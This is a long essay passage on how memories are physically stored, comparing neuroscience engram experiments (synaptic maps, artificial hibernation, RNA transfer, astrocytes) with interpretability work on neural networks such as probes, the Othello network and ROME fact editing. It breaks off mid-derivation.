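If Hebb's postulate is right, cells that were active together during learning should end up better connected to one another than to their neighbours.

Bong-Kiun Kaang's laboratory in Seoul found this pattern with a light microscope. In *Interregional synaptic maps among engram cells underlie memory formation*, Choi, Sim and colleagues gave two sets of neurons complementary pieces of a fluorescent protein, which glow only where a cell from one set meets a cell from the other at a synapse. Two colours let them compare synapses between engram cells with synapses that involved other cells. After fear learning, the connections from engram cells in CA3 to engram cells in CA1, the next stage of the hippocampus, were more numerous and had larger spines.

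The same laboratory has since offered an explanation of Ryan's amnesic mice, which froze when light activated their tagged cells but not when they returned to the training chamber. In Ryan, Roy and colleagues' *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, engram cells normally had stronger synapses and more spines than other cells. A drug that blocks protein production removed both differences, but the engram cells kept their specific connections with one another. The memory may therefore be held in the wiring, and stronger synapses may make it easier to retrieve.

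In *기억이 안 나는 이유, '잉그램 연결'에 있었다*, the Korean journalist 김 describes how Kaang's group tested this on the path from the hippocampus to the amygdala. After fear learning, synapses between engram cells increased in number and their spines grew. One dose of a drug that blocks protein production prevented most of the growth but only some of the increase in number. The mice then froze less in the chamber, but still froze when the researchers activated their engram cells. Repeated doses prevented both changes, and the mice then froze much less even when the researchers activated those cells. This fits the idea that the extra synapses hold a silent memory. But days without normal protein production would also disrupt many changes inside the cells, so the experiment doesn't show that the synapses alone mattered.

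Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, examined the path from CA3 to CA1 in much finer detail and reached a different result. They gave mice a gene for an enzyme that leaves a dark stain under an electron microscope. Cells made the enzyme only if they had been active shortly before the mice received a drug, which the researchers injected half an hour after fear training. About 9% of the cells in the two areas made the enzyme, compared with 2.5% in untrained mice. A week later, the researchers cut blocks of tissue into slices 60 nanometres thick, photographed them and used software to reconstruct the neurons in three dimensions. Each block held about 200,000 synapses.

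The shape of some connections had changed, but the total numbers of spines and terminals had not. Most terminals touch a single spine, but a *multi-synaptic bouton* touches several, usually on different branches. Labelled CA3 fibres had about 1.6 times as many of these boutons as unlabelled ones. About 26% of the multi-synaptic boutons on labelled fibres touched three or more spines, compared with 11% on unlabelled fibres. These differences did not appear in mice that had explored the chamber without a shock. Labelled CA3 neurons did not connect preferentially to labelled CA1 neurons. About 85% of the terminals on labelled CA3 fibres touched unlabelled CA1 cells, and the proportion was similar for unlabelled CA3 fibres.

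Spines touched by labelled fibres were also about 1.3 times as large as other spines, whether or not the receiving cell carried the label. Under Hebb's rule, the activity of both cells should matter, but here the activity of the sending cell seemed to be enough. After learning, the sending cell seemed to connect to more cells, including many that had not been active during the learning.

This counts against the slogan that cells which fire together wire together, at least as a description of this pathway a week after learning. It counts less against Hebb's rule itself, because the label marks only cells whose activity passed a threshold. Some "unlabelled" CA1 cells may have been moderately active and may have followed the rule. Uytiepo and colleagues also suggest that a Hebbian phase could come first, which would reconcile their result with the preferential connections that others saw sooner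 after training. They did find lasting changes at synapses, so a memory could lie in synapses even if Hebb was wrong about which ones change.

### Mice that lost half their synapses

*Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (August 2026) poses a more drastic challenge to the role of individual synapses. Yu-Ju Lin, Kazumasa Tanaka and colleagues taught mice to fear one chamber but not another, or to find sugar pellets in a maze. They then activated a group of neurons that lowers a mouse's body temperature and slows its metabolism, and kept the mice in this state for two days.

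While the mice hibernated, firing in the hippocampus fell by about 70%, according to *记忆“住”在组团的神经突触结构里* (张, 2026). Tanaka told Live Science, in *Memory may not work how we thought*, that synapses began to disappear within 30 minutes and more than half were gone after a day. *How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that the connections later grew back. When the mice woke, they froze in the right chamber and were as good at finding the pellets as mice that had not hibernated. Place cells in the hippocampus also kept their patterns, so the memory had probably not just moved to another part of the brain.

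About half of the synapses had survived, and some kinds were more likely to survive than others. Lin and colleagues labelled synapses between engram cells with a fluorescent marker and then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope. The survivors included spines in contact with multi-synaptic boutons, which Uytiepo and colleagues had found in greater numbers after learning. Clustered engram synapses also tended to survive, but spine size made no apparent difference.

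For comparison, the researchers put other mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a substance that prevents synapses from strengthening. These mice also lost many synapses, but they lost their clusters and memories as well. GEN's *Long term memory loss secrets revealed with artificial hibernation* describes the clusters as a possible "core memory trace" from which the brain rebuilds the rest. If new spines grow where old ones were, whatever guides them there is also part of the stored structure, even if it is not a synapse.

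The comparison is suggestive, but anaesthesia and the added substance also affect the brain in many other ways. Nobody has yet removed only the clusters to see whether the memory disappears, though Tanaka's group hopes to. The researchers also tested the mice after they had woken, when at least some of the lost synapses may have returned, so the result doesn't show that the clusters can produce the behaviour by themselves.

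*Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), from the researchers' institute, WPI-IIIS, goes further and says that long-term memory depends on the arrangement of synapses and not on the strength of individual ones. The study is evidence against one version of the synaptic theory, in which a memory lasts because the spines that learning enlarged stay large. But a memory stored in clusters of synapses would still be stored in synapses, and Tanaka told Live Science that he did not think the study was evidence against LTP, which may well be needed to form the memory.

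A memory spread across many connections should survive the loss of some of them anyway. Suppose a cue acts through 100 connections on the cells for the right response and through 60 on the cells for a wrong one. If each connection has an even chance of vanishing, about 50 and 30 will remain, and the right response will still have more connections than the wrong one more than 99% of the time. A brain that only has to choose between responses can therefore lose half its connections at random and still choose well. The loss of memory in the anaesthetised mice suggests that real memories are less evenly spread than this.

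The number of synapses is a poor guide to memory in other experiments too. Technology Networks' *Cutting Brain Connections Can Boost Memory* reports on Korean researchers who engineered astrocytes, star-shaped cells that surround synapses, to remove connections between CA3 and CA1. About 27% of the excitatory synapses disappeared within three weeks, but the remaining ones grew stronger and the mice reportedly remembered better.

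### Gallistel's objection: how would a synapse store a number?

The psychologist Charles Gallistel thinks that neuroscientists have been looking for memory in the wrong place. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), he and Adam King start from the fact that animals remember quantities, such as lengths of time. A rabbit that gets a puff of air in the eye a quarter of a second after a tone learns to blink at about the time the puff is due. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson showed in 1998 that scrub jays search for worms they hid four hours earlier, but after five days, when the worms will have rotted, they go to their hidden peanuts instead. To do this, a jay apparently has to store when it hid each food and compare that time with the present.

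Gallistel argues that the strength of a connection, as theories of association usually describe it, cannot serve this purpose, because it mixes several facts about the past into one number. Suppose each pairing of a tone and a shock closes part of the gap between a synapse's current strength and a maximum of 1. It closes three quarters of the gap if the shock follows quickly, and half if the shock follows slowly. Then

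- one quick pairing gives a strength of ¾;
- two slow pairings give ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Different events can produce a signal of strength ¾, so a neuron that receives it cannot recover the delay. Gallistel concludes that brains must store quantities in a form that later processes can read, as a computer stores numbers in memory. He suspects that neurons store them in molecules such as RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter. Storing any delay between a tenth of a second and 100 seconds to within 1% takes about 700 distinguishable values, and five letters of RNA allow 4⁵ = 1,024.

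The argument is good against a single synapse that follows a simple rule of association, but less convincing against synapses in general. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that synapses in the rat hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, so three of them could in principle take 26³ = 17,576 different combinations, far more than storing the delay requires. Le Moël and colleagues' bee model uses connection strengths to store the location of food, which is just the kind of readable quantity Gallistel demands. I think he has shown only that the learning rule has to be different from the textbook one.

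Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, list the lack of a clear "read-out" among the molecular theory's main problems. If a strand of RNA stores the quarter-second interval the rabbit learned, some mechanism has to read the RNA and produce a well-timed blink within that same quarter of a second, and nobody has found one.

### Timing inside a single cell

Gallistel's best evidence comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps time movements. A Purkinje cell fires almost constantly, which inhibits the cells it connects to. When a trained animal hears the tone, the cell pauses shortly before the puff of air is due, and the pause allows the blink.

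The usual explanation is that other neurons supply the timing. Different inputs to the Purkinje cell would be active at different moments after the tone, and learning would weaken those active at the right moment. Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues tested this in ferrets in 2014. They bypassed the earlier neurons by stimulating the fibres that lead directly to the Purkinje cell, using regular pulses that carried no information about the delay. They then paired these pulses with a second signal, which the puff of air normally triggers. The cell still learned to pause at the right time, and it kept doing so when drugs blocked the neighbouring inhibitory neurons.

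The experiment makes it likely that something within the Purkinje cell measures the delay. Mace and colleagues call this incompatible with the synaptic theory, which seems right if the theory is that the brain stores only synaptic strengths. But Johansson and colleagues reported a year later that the learned pause depends on a particular receptor, a protein that responds to the chemical the fibres release. The timing mechanism could therefore be slow chemistry at the synapses. We also cannot infer much about other memories from the experiment. A mouse's fear of a chamber, for example, depends on telling one complex scene from another, which a single cell with one timer could hardly do.

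### Moving a memory in RNA

If molecules hold memories, it might be possible to move a memory from one animal to another. James McConnell claimed to have done this with flatworms in the 1960s, but other laboratories could not reliably repeat his results. In 2018, Alexis Bédécarrats, David Glanzman and colleagues tried again with the sea slug *Aplysia*. They sensitised slugs with tail shocks, extracted RNA from their nervous systems and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. A day later, these slugs withdrew their siphons for about 40 seconds on average when touched, far longer than slugs given RNA from untrained animals. A drug that prevents cells from attaching certain chemical marks to their DNA blocked the effect. The RNA also made sensory neurons in a dish easier to excite, but not motor neurons.

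No synapses moved between the slugs, so the RNA must have carried something that produced the change. It is less clear that it carried a memory, because sensitisation makes a slug more reactive to touch in general, and a hormone can also make an animal more reactive. A synaptic theorist can argue that the RNA set off the same cellular changes as a shock, which then strengthened the slug's own synapses. Transferring a fear of one chamber but not another would be much stronger evidence of memory transfer, since the injected molecules would have to affect some connections or cells and spare very similar ones. Mace and colleagues, who are sympathetic to molecular storage, acknowledge that transfer has worked only for simple memories.

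They also point to memories that outlast the brain in which they formed. Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin trained flatworms to feed in a dish with a rough floor, then cut off their heads and let new ones grow. After a short reminder, the worms settled down to feed there sooner than untrained worms. Some trace must have survived outside the old brain, though it could have been in the synapses of the nerve cords that run along the body. Moths that learned to avoid a smell as caterpillars can still avoid it as adults, after most of the brain has been rebuilt. But in Douglas Blackiston's experiments, only caterpillars trained late in development kept the memory, as one would expect if it lay in neurons that form late and survive the rebuilding.

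Several theorists give both kinds of change a role. Gold and Glanzman suggest that synapses hold a memory at first and that marks on the cell's DNA preserve some memories for longer. Samuel Gershman proposes that molecules inside neurons store facts, while synapses store the means of reasoning with them. *A computational framework for epigenetic plasticity in memory* describes a simulation closer to the first idea. The simulated network forgets as its synapses decay, but chemical changes like these can make up for the loss. In a brain that worked this way, the marks would help maintain a memory, but its content would still depend on which cells connect to which.

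### When the active cells change

Even the cells that respond to a familiar place change from week to week, an effect called *representational drift*. In a 2013 study, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed place cells in mice for over a month. Only about 15–25% of the cells active on one day were active on any other given day, though the mice kept visiting the same place. The cells that did reappear kept their preferred spots, and there were enough of them to work out where the mouse was. Uytiepo and colleagues cite a similar finding for fear memories, in which only 16% of the CA1 cells active during learning were active again at recall.

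The two-weight network shows why drift is a problem. With weights (3, 1), it returns 4 for the input (1, 1). If the same event produces the pattern (2, 0) a month later, the old weights return 6, and the first weight must fall to 2 to keep the answer at 4. So if the active cells drift, either their output connections must change to match or a stable core of cells must hold the memory. Ziv's overlapping cells or the clusters that survived hibernation could be such a core, but nobody has shown that these are the same thing.

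Drift therefore rules out a fixed set of cells that always fires for a given memory, but not a lasting engram. Mace and colleagues cite the philosopher Sarah Robins, who argues that the parts of a stable memory need not correspond one to one with particular neurons. A memory could last while the neurons that hold it change, provided that the new neurons take over the roles of the old ones.

### Do astrocytes store anything?

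The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) reports that researchers now argue that astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, hold part of a memory. Uytiepo and colleagues found that astrocytes had larger areas of contact with the terminals of labelled neurons, about 50% larger for multi-synaptic boutons. That finding is a correlation, but in 2024 Michael Williamson, Benjamin Deneen and colleagues manipulated astrocytes directly. They tagged astrocytes that had switched on c-fos while mice learned to fear a chamber. Activating these astrocytes later made the mice freeze in a different chamber, and removing a particular gene from them impaired recall.

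These are the same kinds of test that provided the evidence for engram neurons, and they have the same weakness. Astrocytes influence the neurons around them, so activating the right astrocytes may only excite nearby engram cells. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* calls the findings preliminary compared with those on neurons, and Mace and colleagues find no direct causal evidence that astrocytes are a primary store. One way to get such evidence would be to restore an amnesic mouse's astrocytes to their trained state, leave its neurons unchanged, and test whether it fears the chamber again.

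### An engram as a causal pattern

Mace and colleagues take this variety of candidates as a reason to stop looking for one physical thing, and propose that an engram is a *causal motif*, a recurring pattern that links a learning event to the later re-enactment of a specific behaviour. Synapses might form the pattern in one case and molecules in another, or both might do so at different stages of the same memory. Evolution has kept the genes of all animals in DNA because offspring must be able to read what their parents pass on. Memories don't have to be readable by offspring, so different species, or different parts of one brain, may store them differently.

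Mace and colleagues use the example of a folded napkin. The crease is a lasting change left by a past event, so on a loose definition the napkin has a memory of being folded. They want to exclude the napkin by looking at what a trace does, and they conclude that the memory is the process of recall and not the altered structure. But the usual definition already excludes it, because Josselyn and Tonegawa require that an engram cell become active again at recall, and no part of a napkin does that.

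Identifying memory with recall also fails to explain how Ryan's amnesic mice retained something while they were not recalling it. A lasting structure explains this. Tying the engram to a specific behaviour is awkward too, because mice with a false memory of a chamber both froze in it and chose to avoid it, and it would be odd to say they had a separate engram for each response.

The idea that many structures can do the same job survives these objections, but it has to be testable. If any structure that connects learning with behaviour counts as realising the pattern, then no discovery about synapses, RNA or astrocytes could count against it. Mace and colleagues accept that evidence could rule out the existence of many kinds of engram. One test would be to teach the same animal to fear a chamber and to blink at the right moment, and then disrupt one kind of change at a time. If removing clusters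 of synapses erased the fear and spared the timing of the blink, while interfering with the Purkinje cell's chemistry did the reverse, the two memories would have different physical bases. If every memory tested depended on the same kind of change, there would be little reason to define the engram without referring to that change.

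## Decoding internal activity and testing whether the system uses it

Knowing which synapses hold a memory would not by itself reveal what the memory is about. Researchers can instead record the activity inside a brain or network while it works, try to decode some fact about the world from the recording, and then test whether the system uses that fact. Ziv's group did the decoding step when it worked out a mouse's location from the activity of its place cells. In artificial networks, researchers usually decode with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a given piece of information from the network's activations.

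### What a probe's success shows

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes to detect moral themes such as harm or unfairness in the activations of a small open language model, OLMo-2 1B. Each theme had 40 pairs of sentences, each pairing a sentence on the theme with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Averaging the activations at each layer over each sentence gave 2,048 numbers per sentence and layer. A probe multiplies each number by its own weight, then adds up the products and a constant. If the total is above zero, the probe classifies the sentence as being about harm, for example. Training on 32 of the pairs adjusts the 2,048 weights and the constant but leaves the language model unchanged. The other eight pairs test the trained probe.

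Those eight pairs matter because a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can nearly always fit 64 sentences, even if their labels are random. Only success on new sentences shows that the activations carry information about harm.

Even then, the model may not use this information. Suppose the two-weight network has weights (3, 0), so it returns 3 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). A probe of the second input can distinguish the two cases every time, although that input has no effect on the answer.

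A probe may also work out much of the answer itself, as a good chess player can work out a position from a list of moves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them. They tested probes that used activations from a language model called ELMo to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

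| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task, but it learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

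*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control gives it the same label everywhere, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. The objection is fair, but researchers can design a control for whichever shortcut concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when the researchers transplanted them. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only how early a state occurred. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real labels than on the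 shuffled ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a model encodes a property. That seems right if "encodes" means that the information is present and easy to read. But information can be just as easy to read when it has no effect on what the network does.

### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the pattern meets the first condition. Testing the other two requires changing the activations.

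To test whether the system uses the information, the experimenter removes it and sees whether performance gets worse. Harding points out that nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so a change that stops one probe from decoding it may leave it in a form those layers can still read. She therefore asks for a change that works against every plausible probe, though she admits that deciding which probes are plausible is an open problem.

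The change must also leave all other information intact. Harding imagines a language model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". It correctly prefers "waves" to "wave", perhaps because its activations encode that "man" is singular. An experimenter removes the information about number, and the preference disappears. But the same activations also encode the sentence's grammar, and the change may have scrambled that too. The preference could then have disappeared because the model no longer had the information about which noun goes with the verb. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they block protein production to weaken synapses, because this also disturbs much else in the cell.

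For the third condition, Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, an experimenter could change the activations so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether the model's classification of the sentence improves.

Information alone cannot explain such mistakes. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prisms that shift her view, so that she reaches to the left for an object on the right. Her brain state depends on what is in front of her just as reliably as anyone else's, so it carries the same amount of information, yet she gets the location wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) nevertheless drops Harding's third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves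 explain success and failure. That may be right, since a system can also fail by misusing correct information, but the condition is still useful because it suggests correcting one supposed error inside a network and checking whether the answer improves. An improvement is much less likely to happen by accident than a decline, since almost any damage makes a network perform worse.

### The Othello network

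In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used a board game to test both what information a network's internal activity contains and whether the network uses it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. They represented each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols and did not give the network the rules or show it a board.

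After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version that learned from championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, Li and colleagues trained another version on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

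They then trained probes to read the state of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% with an untrained network. MLP probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but about 26% with an untrained network. The MLP probes probably weren't working out the board from the moves by themselves, since they did so much worse on the untrained network.

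To test whether the network used this inner board, Li and colleagues changed its activations partway through its computation so that the probe decoded the other colour on a chosen square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Its predictions therefore followed the altered board, which is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probe decodes.

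The inner board is temporary activity, like the peak in the fly's compass. The stored structure is the set of weights that builds the board from the moves so far and uses it to choose the next move. The board is a good candidate for a structural representation, since the network uses it as a stand-in for the real position.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75%.

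Arithmetic explains the gap. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and t is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a disc is "mine" when c × t = 1. If the activations hold this product, a probe must multiply it by t to recover the colour, but a linear probe can only add up weighted activations. It can tell filled squares from empty ones but does no better than chance on the colours. On average about half the squares are filled, and it gets about half of those wrong, or 25% of the board.

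The linear code made the board easy to change. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. Errors averaged 0.10 with this change and 2.72 without it. Removing a disc in the same way left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. Their finding also shows that when a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the researcher didn't think to look for.

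Other networks show the same result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy when they matched internal states to the board without supervision. They call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work. It is stronger evidence that such networks contain information about the board, but the edits to internal activity remain better evidence that a network uses that information.

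### Right answers from a patchy map

Other experiments suggest that a network can give mostly correct answers without a consistent model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave legal turns. But when two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both, and the networks often treated them differently. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets that do not exist. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

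In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet. The formula that best fitted its answers was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but it could still have learned something general about orbits, as Kepler did when he accurately described their shape decades before Newton explained them.

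*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reports that many units in the Othello network follow local rules, such as updating a few squares when a certain move occurs next to certain filled squares. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board in the second half of the game still changed its predictions, leaving 0.112 errors instead of 1.988, so the network seems to use both the shortcuts and the board.

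Whether this network has a "world model" depends partly on what the phrase means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition based on probes. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the input it produces, f₁ the part of the network that turns this input into activations, and g a simple function such as a linear probe. The activations contain a world model if

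g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. In Othello, w is a game in progress, α(w) is the list of moves and φ(w) is the position on the board. The equation requires that reading the activations with a simple probe gives the same position as looking at the board. It only has to hold approximately, and perhaps only for some states of the world.

Three more conditions exclude trivial cases:

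- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the input. Whether a square is filled fails this condition, because the list of moves shows which squares the players have used. The colours of the discs pass it.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output. A list of legal moves does not reveal the colour of every disc.
- It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it, as the edits to the board showed.

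Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that linear probes can decode the locations of places from language models' internal activity. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reply that simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so more work is needed to show that the models learned one.

By this definition, the Othello network has a world model that explains part of its behaviour. A program that played noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table would not have one, for much the same reason that Block denied intelligence to his conversing machine. Vafa and colleagues instead test whether all of a network's answers fit a single consistent world. A network could use an internal model of the board and still fail their tests, because it also relies on shortcuts that the model doesn't constrain. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a world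 model and partly about how much of a network's behaviour the model accounts for. The second question matters because, as the taxi experiments show, someone who knew only that a network gave good directions on ordinary days would predict its behaviour badly when a street was closed.

### Stimulating place cells for a reward

*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) probably describes the closest experiment in a brain. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track with their heads held still. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a certain zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. The researchers recorded about 600 neurons in CA1 during each session and identified the place cells for the reward zone and those for the start of the track. They then used light to activate one of these groups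 as the mouse passed the middle of the track.

When researchers activated place cells for the reward zone, the mice licked more at that point, before reaching the zone. On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. Activating a larger number of neurons that were not place cells had no such effect, so general excitation probably doesn't explain the licking.

The light may have simply triggered licking, since these cells are normally active while the mouse licks, but the results from the cells for the start of the track make this less likely. When the researchers activated those cells in the middle of the track, licking did not increase, but the mice ran past the reward zone more often, as one would expect if they took themselves to be further back than they were. This happened after the light had gone off. The evidence is still less exact than in Othello, because the light only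 changed how often mice licked or overran the reward zone, whereas the edits to the board changed which moves the network predicted.

Liu and colleagues had activated engram cells without knowing what any of them represented. Robinson and colleagues first worked out which place each cell stood for, then used this to predict what the mouse would do.

### Why changing the activity can still mislead

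Researchers can decode a system's activity to find out what an observer could learn from it, then change that activity to see what the system does. The intervention is more convincing when decoding has already suggested a specific result. For example, random damage to the Othello network would be unlikely to have produced exactly the moves that become legal when one chosen disc changes colour.

However, an intervention can push a system into a state it never enters by itself. Suppose a network's output is a + max(0, b − 10), where a and b are activations and b carries some information that a probe can read. If b never exceeds 10 in normal use, it never affects the output. An experimenter who sets b to 14 will see the output rise by 4 and may wrongly conclude that the network normally uses the information. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that edits to a real language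 model can work through a normally inactive route like this.

Even when the altered Othello board was a possible one, the edits created an unnatural conflict, because the list of moves still implied that the disc was white while the edited activations implied that it was black. In one example that Li and colleagues describe, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only because they repeated the edit at later layers. In the mice, the light on average made cells less active than they naturally are in their preferred spots, so it did not generally overdrive them. But it activated reward-zone cells while the mouse was looking at the middle of the track, which is an unnatural combination. The stimulation also had effects that outlasted it. Place cells shifted their preferred spots towards the middle of the track. In sessions where the researchers had activated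 reward-zone cells, the mice also licked less in the reward zone during the final five minutes, after the stimulation had stopped.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing networks outside the states they normally reach. If the predictions follow the inner board even when no game could produce it, the network has not just memorised what to do in familiar positions. This shows that the network can use a board, but not how much it relies on one in ordinary play. To find that out, an experimenter could take two real games that lead to almost the same position, copy the activations for one disc from the first game into the second, and check whether the predicted moves change in the same way.

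## Editing facts in the weights of language models

Changing an activation affects only one run of a network, while changing a weight affects every later run. If researchers knew which weights stored a fact, they should be able to change the fact by editing those weights. They can already edit weights to make a language model answer as though a single fact were different, often with little effect on its other answers. But a successful edit is surprisingly weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

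### Keys that match patterns

Most editing methods change the MLP layers, which compare their input with a set of keys and add up the corresponding values. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys and values respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They chose 160 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the text.

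The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. People are good at finding patterns, and only one student judged each key, but 65–80% of the texts fitted a pattern the student had described. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares such memories with networks that researchers train specially to extract readable features.

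The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues used each value to rank possible next tokens, then compared the top-ranked token with the one that followed in the text that best matched the value's key. In the upper layers, the two agreed up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but leaves most values unexplained. A typical text also activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top-ranked token of every value. An MLP layer therefore seems closer to distributed storage than to a dictionary with one entry per fact.

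### Corrupting a sentence and restoring it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle":

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation.
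2. In the second run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but reset the activations at one token and one layer to their values from the first run.

The effect of that token and layer is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where restoring the activations brings back the answer.

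For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the activations in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. The words "is in downtown" come after that token, so the activations there cannot yet reflect that the prompt concerns a location. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve many facts about a subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention later carries the relevant one to the end of the prompt. In support of this, restoring MLP outputs at the name's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

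However, restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing. The researchers got the 6.6 points by restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, so the recall they found was spread over much of the network. Some facts also did not fit the pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### The rank-one edit

Tracing concerns activations, so Meng and colleagues needed another test for the weights. They designed an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes W, the second of an MLP layer's two tables of weights. They use the word "key" differently from Geva and colleagues. In ROME, a key k is the whole list of activations that reaches W when the model reads a name, and the value v is the list that W returns. A fact can therefore involve every weight in W.

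To make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a program first runs the model on several texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the activations to get k. It then gets v by adjusting the layer's output in small steps until the model continues the prompt with "Rome". A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

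The remaining task is to find a change to W that returns v for k while disturbing other stored keys as little as possible. Consider one output, with its list of weights w. Let r be the amount by which w · k falls short of the new value, and let d be the change to w. The edit requires

d · k = r

and, among all changes that achieve this, the one with the smallest total disturbance to the stored keys k₁, k₂, and so on:

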